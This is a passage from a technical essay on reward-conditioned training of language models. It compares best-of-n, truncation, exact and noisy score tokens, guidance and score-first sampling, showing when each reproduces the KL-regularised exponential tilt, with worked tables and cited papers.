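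For $n = 10$ that is 1.40 nats. The table compares best-of-10 with the truncation and the tilt that have the same KL divergence from the base model, again for normally distributed scores. The win rate is the chance that a sample scores higher than an independent sample from the base model.

| Policy at 1.40 nats | Mean score | Win rate against the base | Largest factor on any text |
|---|---|---|---|
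| Truncation to the top 24.6 percent | 1.28 | 0.88 | 4.1 |
| Best-of-10 | 1.54 | 0.91 | 10 |
| Exponential tilt | 1.67 | 0.88 | no limit |

The tilt necessarily has the highest mean score, because it is optimal for the score that goes into it. Best-of-10 has a higher win rate than the other two, because win rate counts a narrow win the same as a three-point win, while the tilt puts more weight on large margins. A developer who cares about win rate should therefore tilt by a different quantity.

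*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) also finds that plain best-of-n falls short of the best trade-off between reward and KL. In the paper's plotted example, the gap closes at around 50 samples. With normally distributed scores, a gap remains at 50 samples, where best-of-n has a mean of 2.25 and the tilt with equal KL has a mean of 2.42. The paper's variant picks one of the $n$ samples at random with exponential weights, and its KL divergence from the tilt shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

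These formulas assume that no two samples tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that for discrete outputs $\log n - (n-1)/n$ is only an upper bound, and gives an example in which the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$ for any $n$. *BoNBoN Alignment* argues in response that the bound is nearly exact in practice because each single response is so improbable. That is reasonable for a reward model that outputs many decimals, but less so for a judge that scores in whole numbers from 1 to 5. With a pass/fail score, best-of-n with random tie-breaking keeps the base odds among passing responses and among failing ones, and passes with probability $1-(1-q)^n$, so it is exactly a tilt. Raising the pass rate from 0.1 to 0.9, as in Dymetman's example, takes 22 samples.

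For scores without ties, best-of-n is truncation with a threshold that varies from one draw to the next. Given the second-highest score among the $n$ samples, the winner is distributed as a base sample conditioned on scoring above that value. In the comparison at 1.40 nats, varying the threshold in this way recovers about two thirds of the gap in mean score between a fixed bin and the tilt.

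## What a continuous score token defines

With noise-free labels, a continuous score moves the model further from the exponential tilt than a bin does, because the score is more precise. Noisy labels do produce a kind of tilt, but it weakens as a text's score approaches the requested value and reverses above it.

### The slice at the requested score

If every label gives a text's exact score, then $p(s \mid x)$ is 1 for texts that score $s$ and 0 for all others. After the token for $s$, a perfectly trained model samples from a slice, the base distribution restricted to texts that score $s$. A text that scores slightly higher than $s$ has probability zero, just like the worst text in the corpus. Zhou and Levine write the same target with a small tolerance around the requested score.

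For the six equally likely replies, the token for a score of 5 always produces the fifth reply. The table compares this policy with two others with the same mean score.

| Policy with mean score 5 | Probability of reply 6 | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilt | 0.478 | 0.42 |
| Noise-free "top half" token | 0.333 | 0.69 |
| Exact score token for 5 | 0 | 1.79 |

A slice is the limit of ever narrower bins. If $f(s)$ is the density of scores in the base distribution, a bin of width $\Delta$ around $s$ holds about $f(s)\Delta$ of that distribution and has a KL divergence from it of about $\log(1/(f(s)\Delta))$ nats. Making the bin ten times narrower adds 2.3 nats and barely changes the mean score. For normally distributed scores, a bin a tenth of a standard deviation wide and centred 1.4 standard deviations above the mean has a divergence of 4.2 nats, compared with 0.98 nats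 for the tilt with the same mean.

If a reward model outputs many decimals, probably no two different texts in a corpus share a score. Given an exact score, a perfectly trained model would then reproduce the one text that has it. But real labels have few digits, so a printed "4.7" is a bin from 4.65 to 4.75.

The slice also determines how the model chooses between openings. For continuous returns, where a return is the total reward an agent collects, *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) multiplies the original policy by $f(s \mid \text{action})/f(s)$, with $f$ now the density of the final return. For text, the model reweights each possible next token by the density at $s$ of the scores of texts that continue from it, so leading to texts that score above $s$ does not make an opening more likely.

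*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives a case where this backfires. An agent makes a first choice and then collects points over $H$ steps. After the better choice, each useful action earns a full point, but the agent in the data takes it only a tenth of the time. After the worse choice, each earns half a point, and the agent takes it half the time. A total of exactly $k$ points needs $k$ useful actions after the better choice and $2k$ after the worse one, yet it is $2.5^k$ times as common after the worse one. The worse choice can yield at most $H/2$ points, and up to that total, a higher request makes the worse choice more likely. Only requests above $H/2$ favour the better choice, and at most one episode in $10^{H/2}$ reaches such a total.

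### What the early methods optimised

*Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed giving a network the reward as an input instead of training it to predict the reward. The network receives a command such as "get so much reward within so much time" and learns which actions fulfilled such commands in past experience. Every stretch of experience fulfils some command, so a single trial of 1,000 steps gives about half a million training examples. With discrete actions, the network learns the probability of each action given the command, which is conditioning on a slice.

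Schmidhuber also describes a command for "more than this reward", and notes that far more trajectories satisfy it than satisfy an exact request. The difference between a slice and a truncation was therefore explicit from the start. However, his recipe for this command only approximates a truncation, because it labels each experience with half, three quarters, seven eighths and so on of the reward it earned. A request for more than $t$ then matches experiences that earned $2t$, $4t/3$ or $8t/7$, but not those in between.

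Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, state that their data supervise the policy in matching a reward, not in maximising it. Their derivation nevertheless starts from reward maximisation with a limit on the KL divergence, whose solution is the exponential tilt. They split that solution into two factors:

$$p_\beta(x) = p_0(x \mid s)\; p_\beta(s), \qquad p_\beta(s) \propto p_0(s)\, e^{s/\beta}, \qquad s = r(x) .$$

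The first factor is the ordinary slice. The second is the distribution of requested scores, and only it contains the exponential. During data collection, the method draws the requested scores from a normal distribution used in place of the second factor. At evaluation, it always requests the score one standard deviation above that distribution's mean, so the result is a slice with no tilt, though the derivation could suggest otherwise.

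Kumar and colleagues also weighted training examples by the exponential of their scores, which improved performance substantially. These weights would make no difference to a perfectly trained model, because examples with the same token have the same score and therefore the same weight. The improvement presumably came from a closer fit at high scores, where the weights concentrate training.

The abstract of *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), the best-known paper on the method, says that the model "simply outputs the optimal actions" and also that it generates actions that achieve the desired return. The paper's introductory example shows how both can be true. A model trained on random walks through a graph finds shortest paths by first generating the highest possible return at each node and then conditioning on it, so the optimisation takes place in the choice of requested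 return. *RvS* (2021), which puts many of these methods into one framework, defines the condition as an exact match between the requested value and the average reward.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the two claims coincide under three conditions. The conditional policy is optimal if the environment is deterministic, the requested return occurs in the data, and the request at each starting point equals the best return achievable from there. For text, the last condition requires the user to know the best score available for each prompt, because a user who requests a 4 gets a 4 even when a 5 was available.

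### Noise in the label

Now suppose the label is noisy, so that the printed score is $s = r(x) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is normal with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, use this model of a label in their theory of diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise. Bayes' rule gives the target

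$$p(x \mid s) \propto p_0(x)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{(s - r(x))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

To compare this with a tilt, measure all scores from the base distribution's mean $m$ and expand the square. Up to a constant that is the same for every text, the exponent is

$$\frac{(s-m)\,(r(x)-m)}{\sigma^2} \;-\; \frac{(r(x)-m)^2}{2\sigma^2} .$$

The first term is linear in the score, so alone it would be an exponential tilt of strength $\lambda = (s-m)/\sigma^2$. The second is quadratic and penalises scores far from the mean in either direction. Their sum has slope $(s-r)/\sigma^2$ at score $r$, whereas a tilt has the same slope everywhere. This slope is steep for texts scoring far below the requested score $s$, zero at $s$ and negative above it, so the weight peaks at $s$.

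The first row of the table below shows how likely each of the six replies is after a request for a score of 5 with $\sigma = 1$. The sixth reply is no more likely than the fourth, because both are one point away from the request. The second row shows the tilt with the same mean score, which makes the sixth reply three times as likely as the fourth.

| Target | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean | KL (nats) |
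|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label 5, σ = 1 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.057 | 0.257 | 0.424 | 0.257 | 4.87 | 0.54 |
| Tilt, λ = 0.55 | 0.028 | 0.048 | 0.084 | 0.146 | 0.254 | 0.441 | 4.87 | 0.35 |
| Label 12.8, σ = 5 | 0.051 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 0.176 | 0.245 | 0.328 | 4.47 | 0.17 |
| Tilt, λ = 0.37 | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 | 4.50 | 0.18 |

The third row is close to a tilt. The quadratic term is negligible when it varies by much less than 1 over the scores the model produces, so $\sigma$ has to be several times the spread of the scores. For the six replies, the term varies by at most $3/\sigma^2$, which is 3 at $\sigma = 1$ and 0.12 at $\sigma = 5$. With that much noise, the request has to be extreme to have any effect. A label of 12.8 is more than twice the highest true score, but noise with a standard deviation of 5 produces such labels fairly often.

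### The price of a near-tilt

Normal scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 allow an exact calculation. After a request for $s$, the model's scores are again normal, with mean $s/(1+\sigma^2)$ and variance $v = \sigma^2/(1+\sigma^2)$. A tilt shifts the mean and leaves the variance at 1. The noisy score token therefore acts like a tilt that also narrows the distribution, and its KL divergence exceeds that of the tilt with the same mean by

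$$\tfrac12\,(v - 1 - \log v) .$$

This excess depends only on the noise, not on the request. The table shows what is needed to reach a mean of 1.4, the same mean as for a noise-free "top fifth" token.

| Noise σ | Label to request | Share of labels at least that high | KL (nats) | Excess over the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.41 | 8% | 2.79 | 1.81 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 6% | 1.38 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.4% | 1.08 | 0.10 |
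| 2 | 7.0 | 0.09% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 14.0 | 0.0005% | 0.98 | 0.003 |

The noise-free "top fifth" token has a divergence of 1.61 nats, so a score token with noise of half a standard deviation is closer to the tilt than the bin is, while one with very little noise is much further away. Continuous scores can therefore come closer to a tilt than bins do because of their noise, not their precision. The tokens in the last two rows come within about 0.01 nats of the tilt but require labels that hardly ever occur.

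The average score falls short of the request in every row, and at $\sigma = 1$ it is half the request. This is because a very high label more often belongs to an ordinary text with a large upward error than to a text whose true score is that high. Yuan and colleagues analyse this kind of gap between the requested value and the average reward of the samples. *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024) counts only shortfalls, so samples that score above the request are a success. Both papers nevertheless aim at the conditional distribution, which reduces the weight of texts above the request as well as below it.

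### Stronger guidance sharpens the match

Developers often strengthen a label at sampling time with guidance, which combines the model's predictions with and without the label. In terms of log probabilities, it samples from

$$\log p_0(x) + w\,\big[\log p(x \mid s) - \log p_0(x)\big] ,$$

renormalised, where $w = 1$ is ordinary conditional sampling and larger weights exaggerate the effect of the label. By Bayes' rule, the bracket equals $\log p(s \mid x)$ plus a constant, so the target is $p_0(x)\,p(s \mid x)^w$. It might seem that a large enough $w$ would turn a request for a good score into a push towards ever better ones.

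Zhou and Levine prove that it doesn't. For simplicity they assume Gaussian label noise, and they work with the gradient of the log probability, which is what a diffusion model learns and in which the constants disappear. The guided target is

$$p_0(x)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{w\,(s - r(x))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is exactly the target for labels with variance $\sigma^2/w$. Turning up the guidance has the same effect as cleaning up the labels, and cleaner labels lead back to the slice. For the six replies, with a request for 5 and $\sigma = 1$, guidance with $w = 4$ raises the fifth reply from 0.42 to 0.79. The sixth falls from 0.26 to 0.11, below its base probability of 0.17.

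The result doesn't depend much on the Gaussian assumption. Raising $p(s \mid x)$ to a high power concentrates the distribution on the texts most likely to receive the label $s$. If texts that deserve a 5 are the most likely to be labelled 5, strong guidance favours those texts. With a noisy "good" label, it favours the best texts because they are the most likely to receive that label. Zhou and Levine cite a 2025 result by Frans and colleagues that guidance on a two-valued label improves a policy if the probability of the favourable value increases with quality. For continuous scores, Zhou and Levine make guidance target the tilt by contrasting the predictions for two different scores.

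These formulas describe finished samples. A diffusion model applies guidance at intermediate steps, where Zhou and Levine treat the formula as a practical approximation. A language model that applies the formula token by token, renormalising each time, also only approximates the whole-text target, except at $w = 1$.

### Interpolation as label noise

Chen and colleagues feed the return to the network through a linear embedding, which multiplies the number by a learned vector and adds an offset. *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks* describes code that does the same for small language models, turning the score into a vector as long as a token's, for example 1,024 numbers. Scores of 4.70 and 4.71 are then almost identical inputs, so a smooth network produces almost identical outputs for them. The trained model may therefore behave as if the labels were noisy, even if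 they are exact.

Suppose that the network's prediction for $s$ amounts to pooling the training texts, each with a weight $K(s - r(x))$ that falls off with distance from the request. The learned distribution is then proportional to

$$p_0(x)\, K(s - r(x)) ,$$

which is the target for labels whose noise has density $K$. If $K$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $h$, the network behaves as if it had seen labels with noise of size $h$. If the labels already contain independent Gaussian noise, the variances add up to $\sigma^2 + h^2$.

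Image-generation researchers pool this way deliberately, because few training images share any exact value of a continuous label. *PcDGAN* (2021) describes an earlier method, the continuous conditional GAN, that picks a label from the data, adds random noise to it, and trains on images with labels near the result. *Efficient Covariance-Aware Vicinal Latent Diffusion for Continuous Conditional Image Generation* (2026) uses a similar scheme in which only images with labels near the noisy one can enter training, all with equal probability, so each training step uses a bin around a randomly shifted centre.

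In a language model, nobody chooses $K$, and it may not have a convenient shape. It is probably widest where examples are scarce, which for quality scores is often near the top. Text there tends to become rarer as the score rises, so pooling brings in more text from below the requested score than from above it. $K$ is less predictable when scores are printed as digits, because neighbouring scores such as "4.9" and "5.0" can have no digits in common, and the network has to learn that they are close.

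Pooling can still be valuable. Chen and colleagues compared their model with plain imitation of the highest-return part of the data. On simulated control tasks with plentiful data, the two averaged about the same, 56.1 for their model and 56.7 for imitation of the top tenth. On the Atari game Breakout, with only 1 percent of the available data, their model scored 267.5, compared with 28.5 for imitation of the top tenth and 138.9 for imitation of all of that data. The Breakout score varied widely over three runs, but the gap suggests that the model learned from episodes with other returns, which a strict slice would leave out.

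### Requests beyond the observed scores

Bayes' rule divides by $p(s)$, the frequency of the label $s$ in training. If no text carries the label, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the target distribution is undefined. The training loss has no term for that label either, so two models with the same loss on every possible training text can respond to it entirely differently.

Such requests are still part of the method's appeal. *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks* lists them as a possible benefit over "good" and "bad" tokens, since a user could request a reward of 2 after training on rewards up to 1. Schmidhuber suggests requesting twice the highest reward so far. In his method, the agent then acts on the request, and the result is added to the training data with the reward it actually earned, so even a failed request provides a correct example. A language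 model trained once on a fixed corpus doesn't get this correction.

The evidence on extrapolation is mixed. Chen and colleagues report that their model sometimes extrapolates, for example on the Atari game Seaquest, but its average score there was 2.5 on a scale where a professional player scores 100, so it had a lot of room for improvement. Kumar and colleagues write that their policies might generalise to higher rewards in some cases but not others. Yuan and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a higher request gives a stronger signal but moves the model away from its data, which lowers sample quality. Zhou and Levine report that performance drops sharply at high requests when the data are narrow demonstrations.

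A score can also be common in the corpus but absent for a particular prompt. Brandfonbrener and colleagues require the requested return to occur with at least some probability $\alpha$ from every starting point, which for text means every prompt. If no answer to a hard mathematics question scores above 3 under the base distribution, a request for 5 has no defined target for that question, even if thousands of essays are labeled 5.

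Even a label that occurs in training may be too rare to learn. Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive a bound for imperfectly trained models in which the possible loss of reward grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$. The training loss averages over all labels, so a model can fit a label that appears five times in a million very badly with almost no effect on the average. The noisy labels that come closest to a tilt have this problem because using them requires requesting the most extreme values, which are rare.

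## How labelled text can yield the exponential tilt

A single token produces the exponential tilt only if its label becomes exponentially more common as the score rises. Neither a bin's label, which switches on at a threshold, nor an exact score's label, which appears at only one value, does this. There are five other ways to produce the tilt, each under its own assumption.

### Assigning the label at random

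Anyone who knows the scores can create the required label with a random number generator. Let $r_{\max}$ be the highest possible score, and give text $x$ the label "optimal" with probability

$$p(\text{optimal} \mid x) = e^{(r(x) - r_{\max})/\beta} .$$

Bayes' rule multiplies $p_0(x)$ by this probability, and normalising the result cancels the constant factor $e^{-r_{\max}/\beta}$. A perfectly trained model conditioned on the "optimal" token therefore samples from the exact tilt. For the six equally likely replies at $\lambda = 0.371$, the sixth reply always gets the label, the fifth gets it 69 percent of the time and the first 16 percent. About 48 percent of all samples get the label.

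The label works like the accept step of rejection sampling, which Korbak and colleagues describe as the simplest way to imitate a posterior when generating text. A developer could draw replies from the base model and keep each one with the probability above, which would take about 2.1 draws for each reply kept. Training on the labels requires this extra computation only once, in advance.

The formula comes from control as inference, a framework that *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) sets out. The framework gives each step of a sequence its own optimality variable, like the one in the Bayesian reading of RLHF. Conditioning on "yes" at every step therefore weights the sequence by the exponential of its total reward.

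Subtracting $r_{\max}$ keeps the probability from exceeding 1, but the labeller has to know the maximum, which is generally unknown for long-run totals of reward, as *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control* (2021) notes. Levine also offers a version that replaces the variable with an unnormalised factor $e^{r}$, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents it as a way to allow positive rewards. That works in a derivation but not for labelling, because a labeller can't assign a label with a probability above 1.

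A labeller who doesn't know the maximum score has to choose a cap and label every text above it, which makes the weight exponential below the cap and flat above it. Suppose scores are normal with standard deviation 1 and the target is the tilt that raises the mean by 1.4. With a cap 4 standard deviations above the mean, only about 0.5 percent of samples from the tilt lie in the flat region, but fewer than 1 percent of training texts get the label. Lowering the cap to 3 standard deviations raises the share of labelled texts to 4 percent but puts 5.5 percent of samples from the tilt in the flat region. The noise-free "top fifth" token reaches the same mean with a label on 20 percent of texts.

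Weighting each text's training loss by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ has the same target and needs no label, but a few texts can then dominate the training. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) show in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* that such weights make the gradients within a training batch uneven, which can limit what the model learns from each batch. Zhou and Levine cap the weights at 100 when they test this method, so a text's weight stops growing once its score is about $4.6\beta$ points above the score that gives a weight of 1.

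All of this assumes that the writer controls everything that affects the score. If chance also affects it, conditioning on "optimal" is too optimistic. Levine shows that the conditioned policy values an action by the average of the exponentiated outcomes, so one excellent outcome can outweigh a likely disaster. Suppose $\beta = 1$, a safe action always earns 2 points, and a gamble earns 4 or −4 with equal chance. Conditioning on "optimal" then favours the gamble by 3.7 to 1. The true optimum of the KL-penalised objective favours the safe action by 7.4 to 1, because it uses the gamble's average score of 0. This problem arises in a conversation if the score depends on how a person happens to reply, but not in a text written by the model alone.

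### A rater with logistic noise

Human raters may supply the randomness themselves. Suppose a rater perceives the score $r(x) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ has a logistic distribution with scale $\tau$, and answers "yes" when the perceived score reaches $t$. The label's probability is then a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

$$p(\text{yes} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x)-t)/\tau}} .$$

The Bradley–Terry model, which developers commonly use to fit reward models to human comparisons, gives the same formula for the chance that a rater prefers $x$ to a fixed text with score $t$.

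Well below the threshold, the probability that the rater says "yes" is close to $e^{(r(x)-t)/\tau}$, which is the weight for a tilt with $\beta = \tau$. Well above it, the probability is close to 1, so good and excellent texts get nearly the same weight, as in a truncation. In between, the slope of the log probability is $1/\tau$ times the chance that the rater says "no". That chance is one half at the threshold, so the tilt has half its full strength there.

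A strict rater comes closer to the tilt because nearly every text falls well below the threshold. The table shows the six replies after a "yes" token, with $\tau = 2.69$ to match $\lambda = 0.371$.

| Rater's threshold | Share of "yes" labels | Reply 1 | Reply 6 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 50% | 0.094 | 0.239 | 4.01 |
| 6 | 30% | 0.075 | 0.278 | 4.21 |
| 12 | 4.8% | 0.057 | 0.336 | 4.46 |
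| Exponential tilt | – | 0.054 | 0.347 | 4.50 |

The last rater demands twice the highest possible score and says "yes" only by mistake. These mistakes approximate the tilt well because logistic noise has an exponential tail. Normal noise has a thinner tail, so the log probability of a "yes" falls more and more steeply below the threshold, and the worst texts lose more weight than under any single tilt. The developer doesn't choose $\beta$ here either, because it depends on how consistent the raters are. As they become more consistent, the model moves towards truncation.

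### Guidance on an optimality label

A label doesn't need an exponential probability to raise the average score. Frans and colleagues prove that reweighting a policy by any function $f$ of quality leaves expected reward the same or higher, as long as $f$ is bounded, is never negative and never decreases as quality rises. For whole texts, the gain has a simple form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{p_0}[r] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{p_0}(r, f)}{\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[f]} , \qquad \pi(x) \propto p_0(x)\, f(r(x)) .$$

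The covariance can't be negative. Of any two texts, the one with the higher score has at least as high a value of $f$, so the product of the difference in score and the difference in $f$ is never below zero. This holds for truncation, the logistic rater and the random "optimal" label, but it isn't guaranteed for a request for one score, because the probability of that label falls again for texts above the requested score.

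Guidance with weight $w$ turns $f$ into $f^w$, which also never decreases, so the guarantee still holds. If $f$ is exponential, guidance gives the tilt with $\beta/w$ in place of $\beta$. A developer can then train one model and choose the strength of the tilt at sampling time. Frans and colleagues regard this as a main advantage over training with exponential weights, which fixes $\beta$ before training. They train a single network to predict both with and without the label by replacing the label with a blank in a tenth of the training examples.

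For control tasks with a separately learned value function, Frans and colleagues used a hard label. An action is "optimal" if its advantage, the expected return minus the policy's average in that situation, is zero or more. Here $f$ is 1 or 0, and raising either number to a positive power leaves it unchanged, so in theory the guidance weight $w$ should make no difference. They point this out, but report that varying $w$ could still improve performance.

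This may happen partly because the network smooths the hard label. It learns from a limited number of actions, so its predictions probably change gradually around the threshold, as if the label were a steep sigmoid. Unlike a hard label, a sigmoid changes when raised to a power. A second cause would remain even with a perfect network. A diffusion policy builds an action by removing noise step by step, and a half-finished action, like a half-finished text, may still end up on either side of the threshold. The probability of the label then lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the weight matters.

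### Whole texts and single tokens

A language model normally applies guidance one token at a time. Suppose there are four equally likely texts, each two tokens long. The second column of this table gives the probability that each text receives a given label.

| Text | Label probability | No guidance ($w = 1$) | Whole-text weighting, $w = 2$ | Token by token, $w = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
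| ab | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ba | 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| bb | 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/4 |

Weighting whole texts by their squared label probabilities gives aa, ab, ba and bb weights of 1, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, so aa gets 2/3 of the total. Guidance applied token by token gives the same result as no guidance. Half of the texts that start with a receive the label, as do half of those that start with b, so each opening keeps probability 1/2 after squaring. After a, only aa can receive the label, so aa gets 1/2. After b, both endings are equally likely to receive it, so ba and bb get 1/4 each.

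In general, let $h$ be the text so far, $v$ a possible next token, and $f(x)$ the label probability of a finished text. The two procedures multiply the base probability of $v$ by different factors:

$$\text{whole text: } \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\!\left[f(x)^w \mid h, v\right] \qquad\qquad \text{token by token: } \left(\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\!\left[f(x) \mid h, v\right]\right)^w .$$

The token-by-token and whole-text factors agree at $w = 1$. For larger weights, the average of the powers exceeds the power of the average, and the difference is greatest when the possible endings vary widely in quality. Token-by-token guidance therefore undervalues openings that could lead to either excellent or terrible text. Levine computes exact whole-text factors by working backwards from the end of the sequence. Ordinary text has far too many continuations for that, so a language model would need a second network to estimate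 the factors.

The same example can show why the weight still matters with a hard label. If aa, ab and ba always receive the label and bb never does, whole-text weighting gives the first three a probability of 1/3 each at every $w$. An opening a always leads to the label and an opening b does so half the time, so token-by-token guidance with $w = 2$ makes a four times as likely as b. The texts aa and ab then have probability 0.4 each, and ba has 0.2. Guidance favours the safer opening even if ba is the best text. Something similar probably happens in the diffusion policies.

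### Contrasting two score tokens

Guidance on a single noisy score sharpens the match with the requested score and never becomes a tilt. Zhou and Levine get the tilt from the same labels by comparing two requests. Take a high score token $y_+$ and a lower one $y_-$, and assume that every label equals the true score plus normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log\frac{p(x \mid y_+)}{p(x \mid y_-)} = \frac{(y_- - r(x))^2 - (y_+ - r(x))^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{const} = \frac{(y_+ - y_-)\,r(x)}{\sigma^2} + \text{const} .$$

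The two squares both contain $r(x)^2$, and these terms cancel. Only a term linear in the score remains. Adding $w$ times this log ratio to $\log p_0(x)$ gives the exponential tilt with strength

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\beta} = \frac{w\,(y_+ - y_-)}{\sigma^2} .$$

Neither label has to be rare. With normally distributed scores and $\sigma = 1$, the labels 0.7 and −0.7 give a tilt with mean 1.4 at $w = 1$, and each is half a standard deviation from the average label. A single noisy score token comes close to this tilt only when the requested label is extremely rare.

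Zhou and Levine prove the result for every noise distribution of the form $h(y)\,e^{T(y)\,r - F(r)}$, in which the score and the label interact only through the product $T(y)\,r$. The term $F(r)$ cancels in the ratio of two labels' probabilities at the same score. A logistic rater's answers also have this form, since $\log p(\text{yes} \mid x) - \log p(\text{no} \mid x)$ is $(r(x)-t)/\tau$. Contrasting "yes" with "no" therefore gives an exact tilt of strength $w/\tau$ at every score, even where the weight from the "yes" label alone is nearly flat.

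Other kinds of noise break the cancellation. With Laplace noise, which falls off exponentially on both sides of the true score, the log ratio rises between $y_-$ and $y_+$ but is flat outside that range. Normal noise also breaks the cancellation if its size differs between texts. For example, a judge who is less consistent about poetry than about code would tilt the distribution of poems less strongly, and would shift the balance between poems and code for reasons other than their scores.

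In their experiments, Zhou and Levine added noise by drawing each training label from a normal distribution around the estimated advantage. The formula implies that only the product $w(y_+ - y_-)$ matters for a given $\sigma$, and they found that different pairs of labels performed about equally well after tuning $w$ for each pair. They also report that labels with no added noise worked well, even though the derivation requires noise. With exact labels, each action has only one possible value, so the ratio is zero, infinite or undefined. The network's smoothing between neighbouring scores probably has the same effect as added noise.

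They also standardised the advantages separately in each situation, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation over several possible actions, so $\beta$ in the original units is proportional to that standard deviation. The equivalent for language models would be to standardise scores over several answers to the same prompt. The tilt would then have about the same KL divergence from the base distribution on every prompt, whereas KL-regularised reward maximisation with one fixed $\beta$ moves further from the base distribution on prompts whose answers vary more in quality.

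Like ordinary guidance, contrastive guidance has an exact target only for finished samples. Applying it token by token in a language model is an approximation, which can be poor even at $w = 1$. In an example with $\sigma = 1$ and two labels one point apart, the texts *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb* have scores 2, 0, 1 and 1. Under the true tilt, which has $\lambda = 1$, 61 percent of texts start with *a*. Contrasting the labels 2 and 1 token by token also gives 61 percent, but contrasting 1 and 0 gives 39 percent, wrongly favouring *b*. The two pairs are equivalent for whole texts but not for openings, because each label's probability is averaged over the endings before the division.

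### Drawing the score before the text

Another route avoids the difference between tokens and texts by drawing the score token itself at random. Kumar and colleagues' split of the tilt into two factors already contains the recipe. Draw a score $s$ with probability proportional to $p_0(s)\,e^{s/\beta}$, put its token in front, and let the model write in the ordinary way. Over many samples, text $x$ appears with probability

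$$\sum_s \frac{p_0(s)\, e^{s/\beta}}{Z}\; p_0(x \mid s) = \frac{p_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z} ,$$

because with exact labels only the term $s = r(x)$ contributes. Each sample comes from a slice, and the mixture of slices is exactly the tilt.

The labels can be noisy. If $s = r(x) + \varepsilon$, the sum becomes $p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$ times the average of $e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$. If the noise is independent of the text, that average is the same for every text, so normalisation removes it. Unlike contrastive guidance, this method doesn't need the noise to have a particular distribution, as long as the average of $e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$ is finite.

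This method does need the distribution of scores for the given prompt. A model can learn that distribution if the score token comes after the prompt and before the answer, because it then predicts the score like any other token. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) used this order in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* to train one model on 41 Atari games. Chen and colleagues' earlier model had put the return before the observation. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) explains that a person has to specify the target return for the earlier model, while the multi-game model sets it through its own predictions.

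Lee and colleagues rounded returns to whole numbers from −20 to 100, which gives 121 possible tokens. The training data came from agents at every stage of learning, from beginner to expert. At each step of a game, the model predicts a probability for every return, and the program adds

$$\kappa\,\frac{R + 20}{120}, \qquad \kappa = 10,$$

to the log probability of return $R$. It draws a return from the result, and the model then chooses an action given that return. This is a tilt with $\beta = 12$ points. Each extra point multiplies a return's odds by 1.087, and the full range multiplies them by about 22,000. The rounding hardly matters, because one point is small compared with $\beta$.

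Lee and colleagues justify the added term with an imagined classifier that labels behaviour "expert" with probability proportional to $e^{\kappa R}$, where $R$ is the rescaled return. This is the same random "optimal" label as before, but they apply it when the model plays instead of when they label the data. The program normalises over 121 numbers, so no probability can exceed 1, and they can change $\kappa$ without retraining.

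Drawing a new return at every step preserves the tilt, provided that earlier draws don't influence later ones. Averaged over the drawn return, each action is weighted by the average exponentiated return of what follows it, which is the factor that Levine computes backwards. This factor brings back the problem with luck, because conditioning on a high return token partly means conditioning on good luck. The problem matters less in Atari games, which involve little chance unless the experimenters add some, and Lee and colleagues left out the usual random repetition of actions when they tested their model.

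The effect of a fixed $\kappa$ depends on how uncertain the return still is. If the predicted returns are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 12 points, the tilt raises their mean by 12 points. With a standard deviation of 3, it raises the mean by only 0.75 points. The requested return therefore adapts to what is achievable in each situation, unlike a fixed target return.

The tilt is most vulnerable to errors at the far end of the predicted distribution. Suppose that nearly all games from a certain position end with a return of 0 and none with 100, but the network gives 100 a probability of one in a thousand. The tilt multiplies the odds of 100 by about 4,200, so the program would select it about four times in five. Lee and colleagues drew returns and actions only from the top 85th percentile of the model's predictions, which makes the tilt inexact but probably protects it from such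 errors. They found that a cruder method worked similarly well. It draws 128 returns from a somewhat flattened version of the predicted distribution and uses the highest, which is best-of-n sampling applied to the score token.

### Averaging over many segments

The last route needs no random labels, noise or change to the sampling procedure. Suppose a document consists of $n$ independent segments and its label records only their average score. In documents with a high average, each segment follows a distribution that approaches the exponential tilt as $n$ grows. This is the Gibbs conditioning principle, and Imre Csiszár proved a general version in 1984. In physics, it explains why the probability of finding a small system in a given state falls exponentially with that state's energy when the system exchanges energy with a much larger one and their total energy is fixed.

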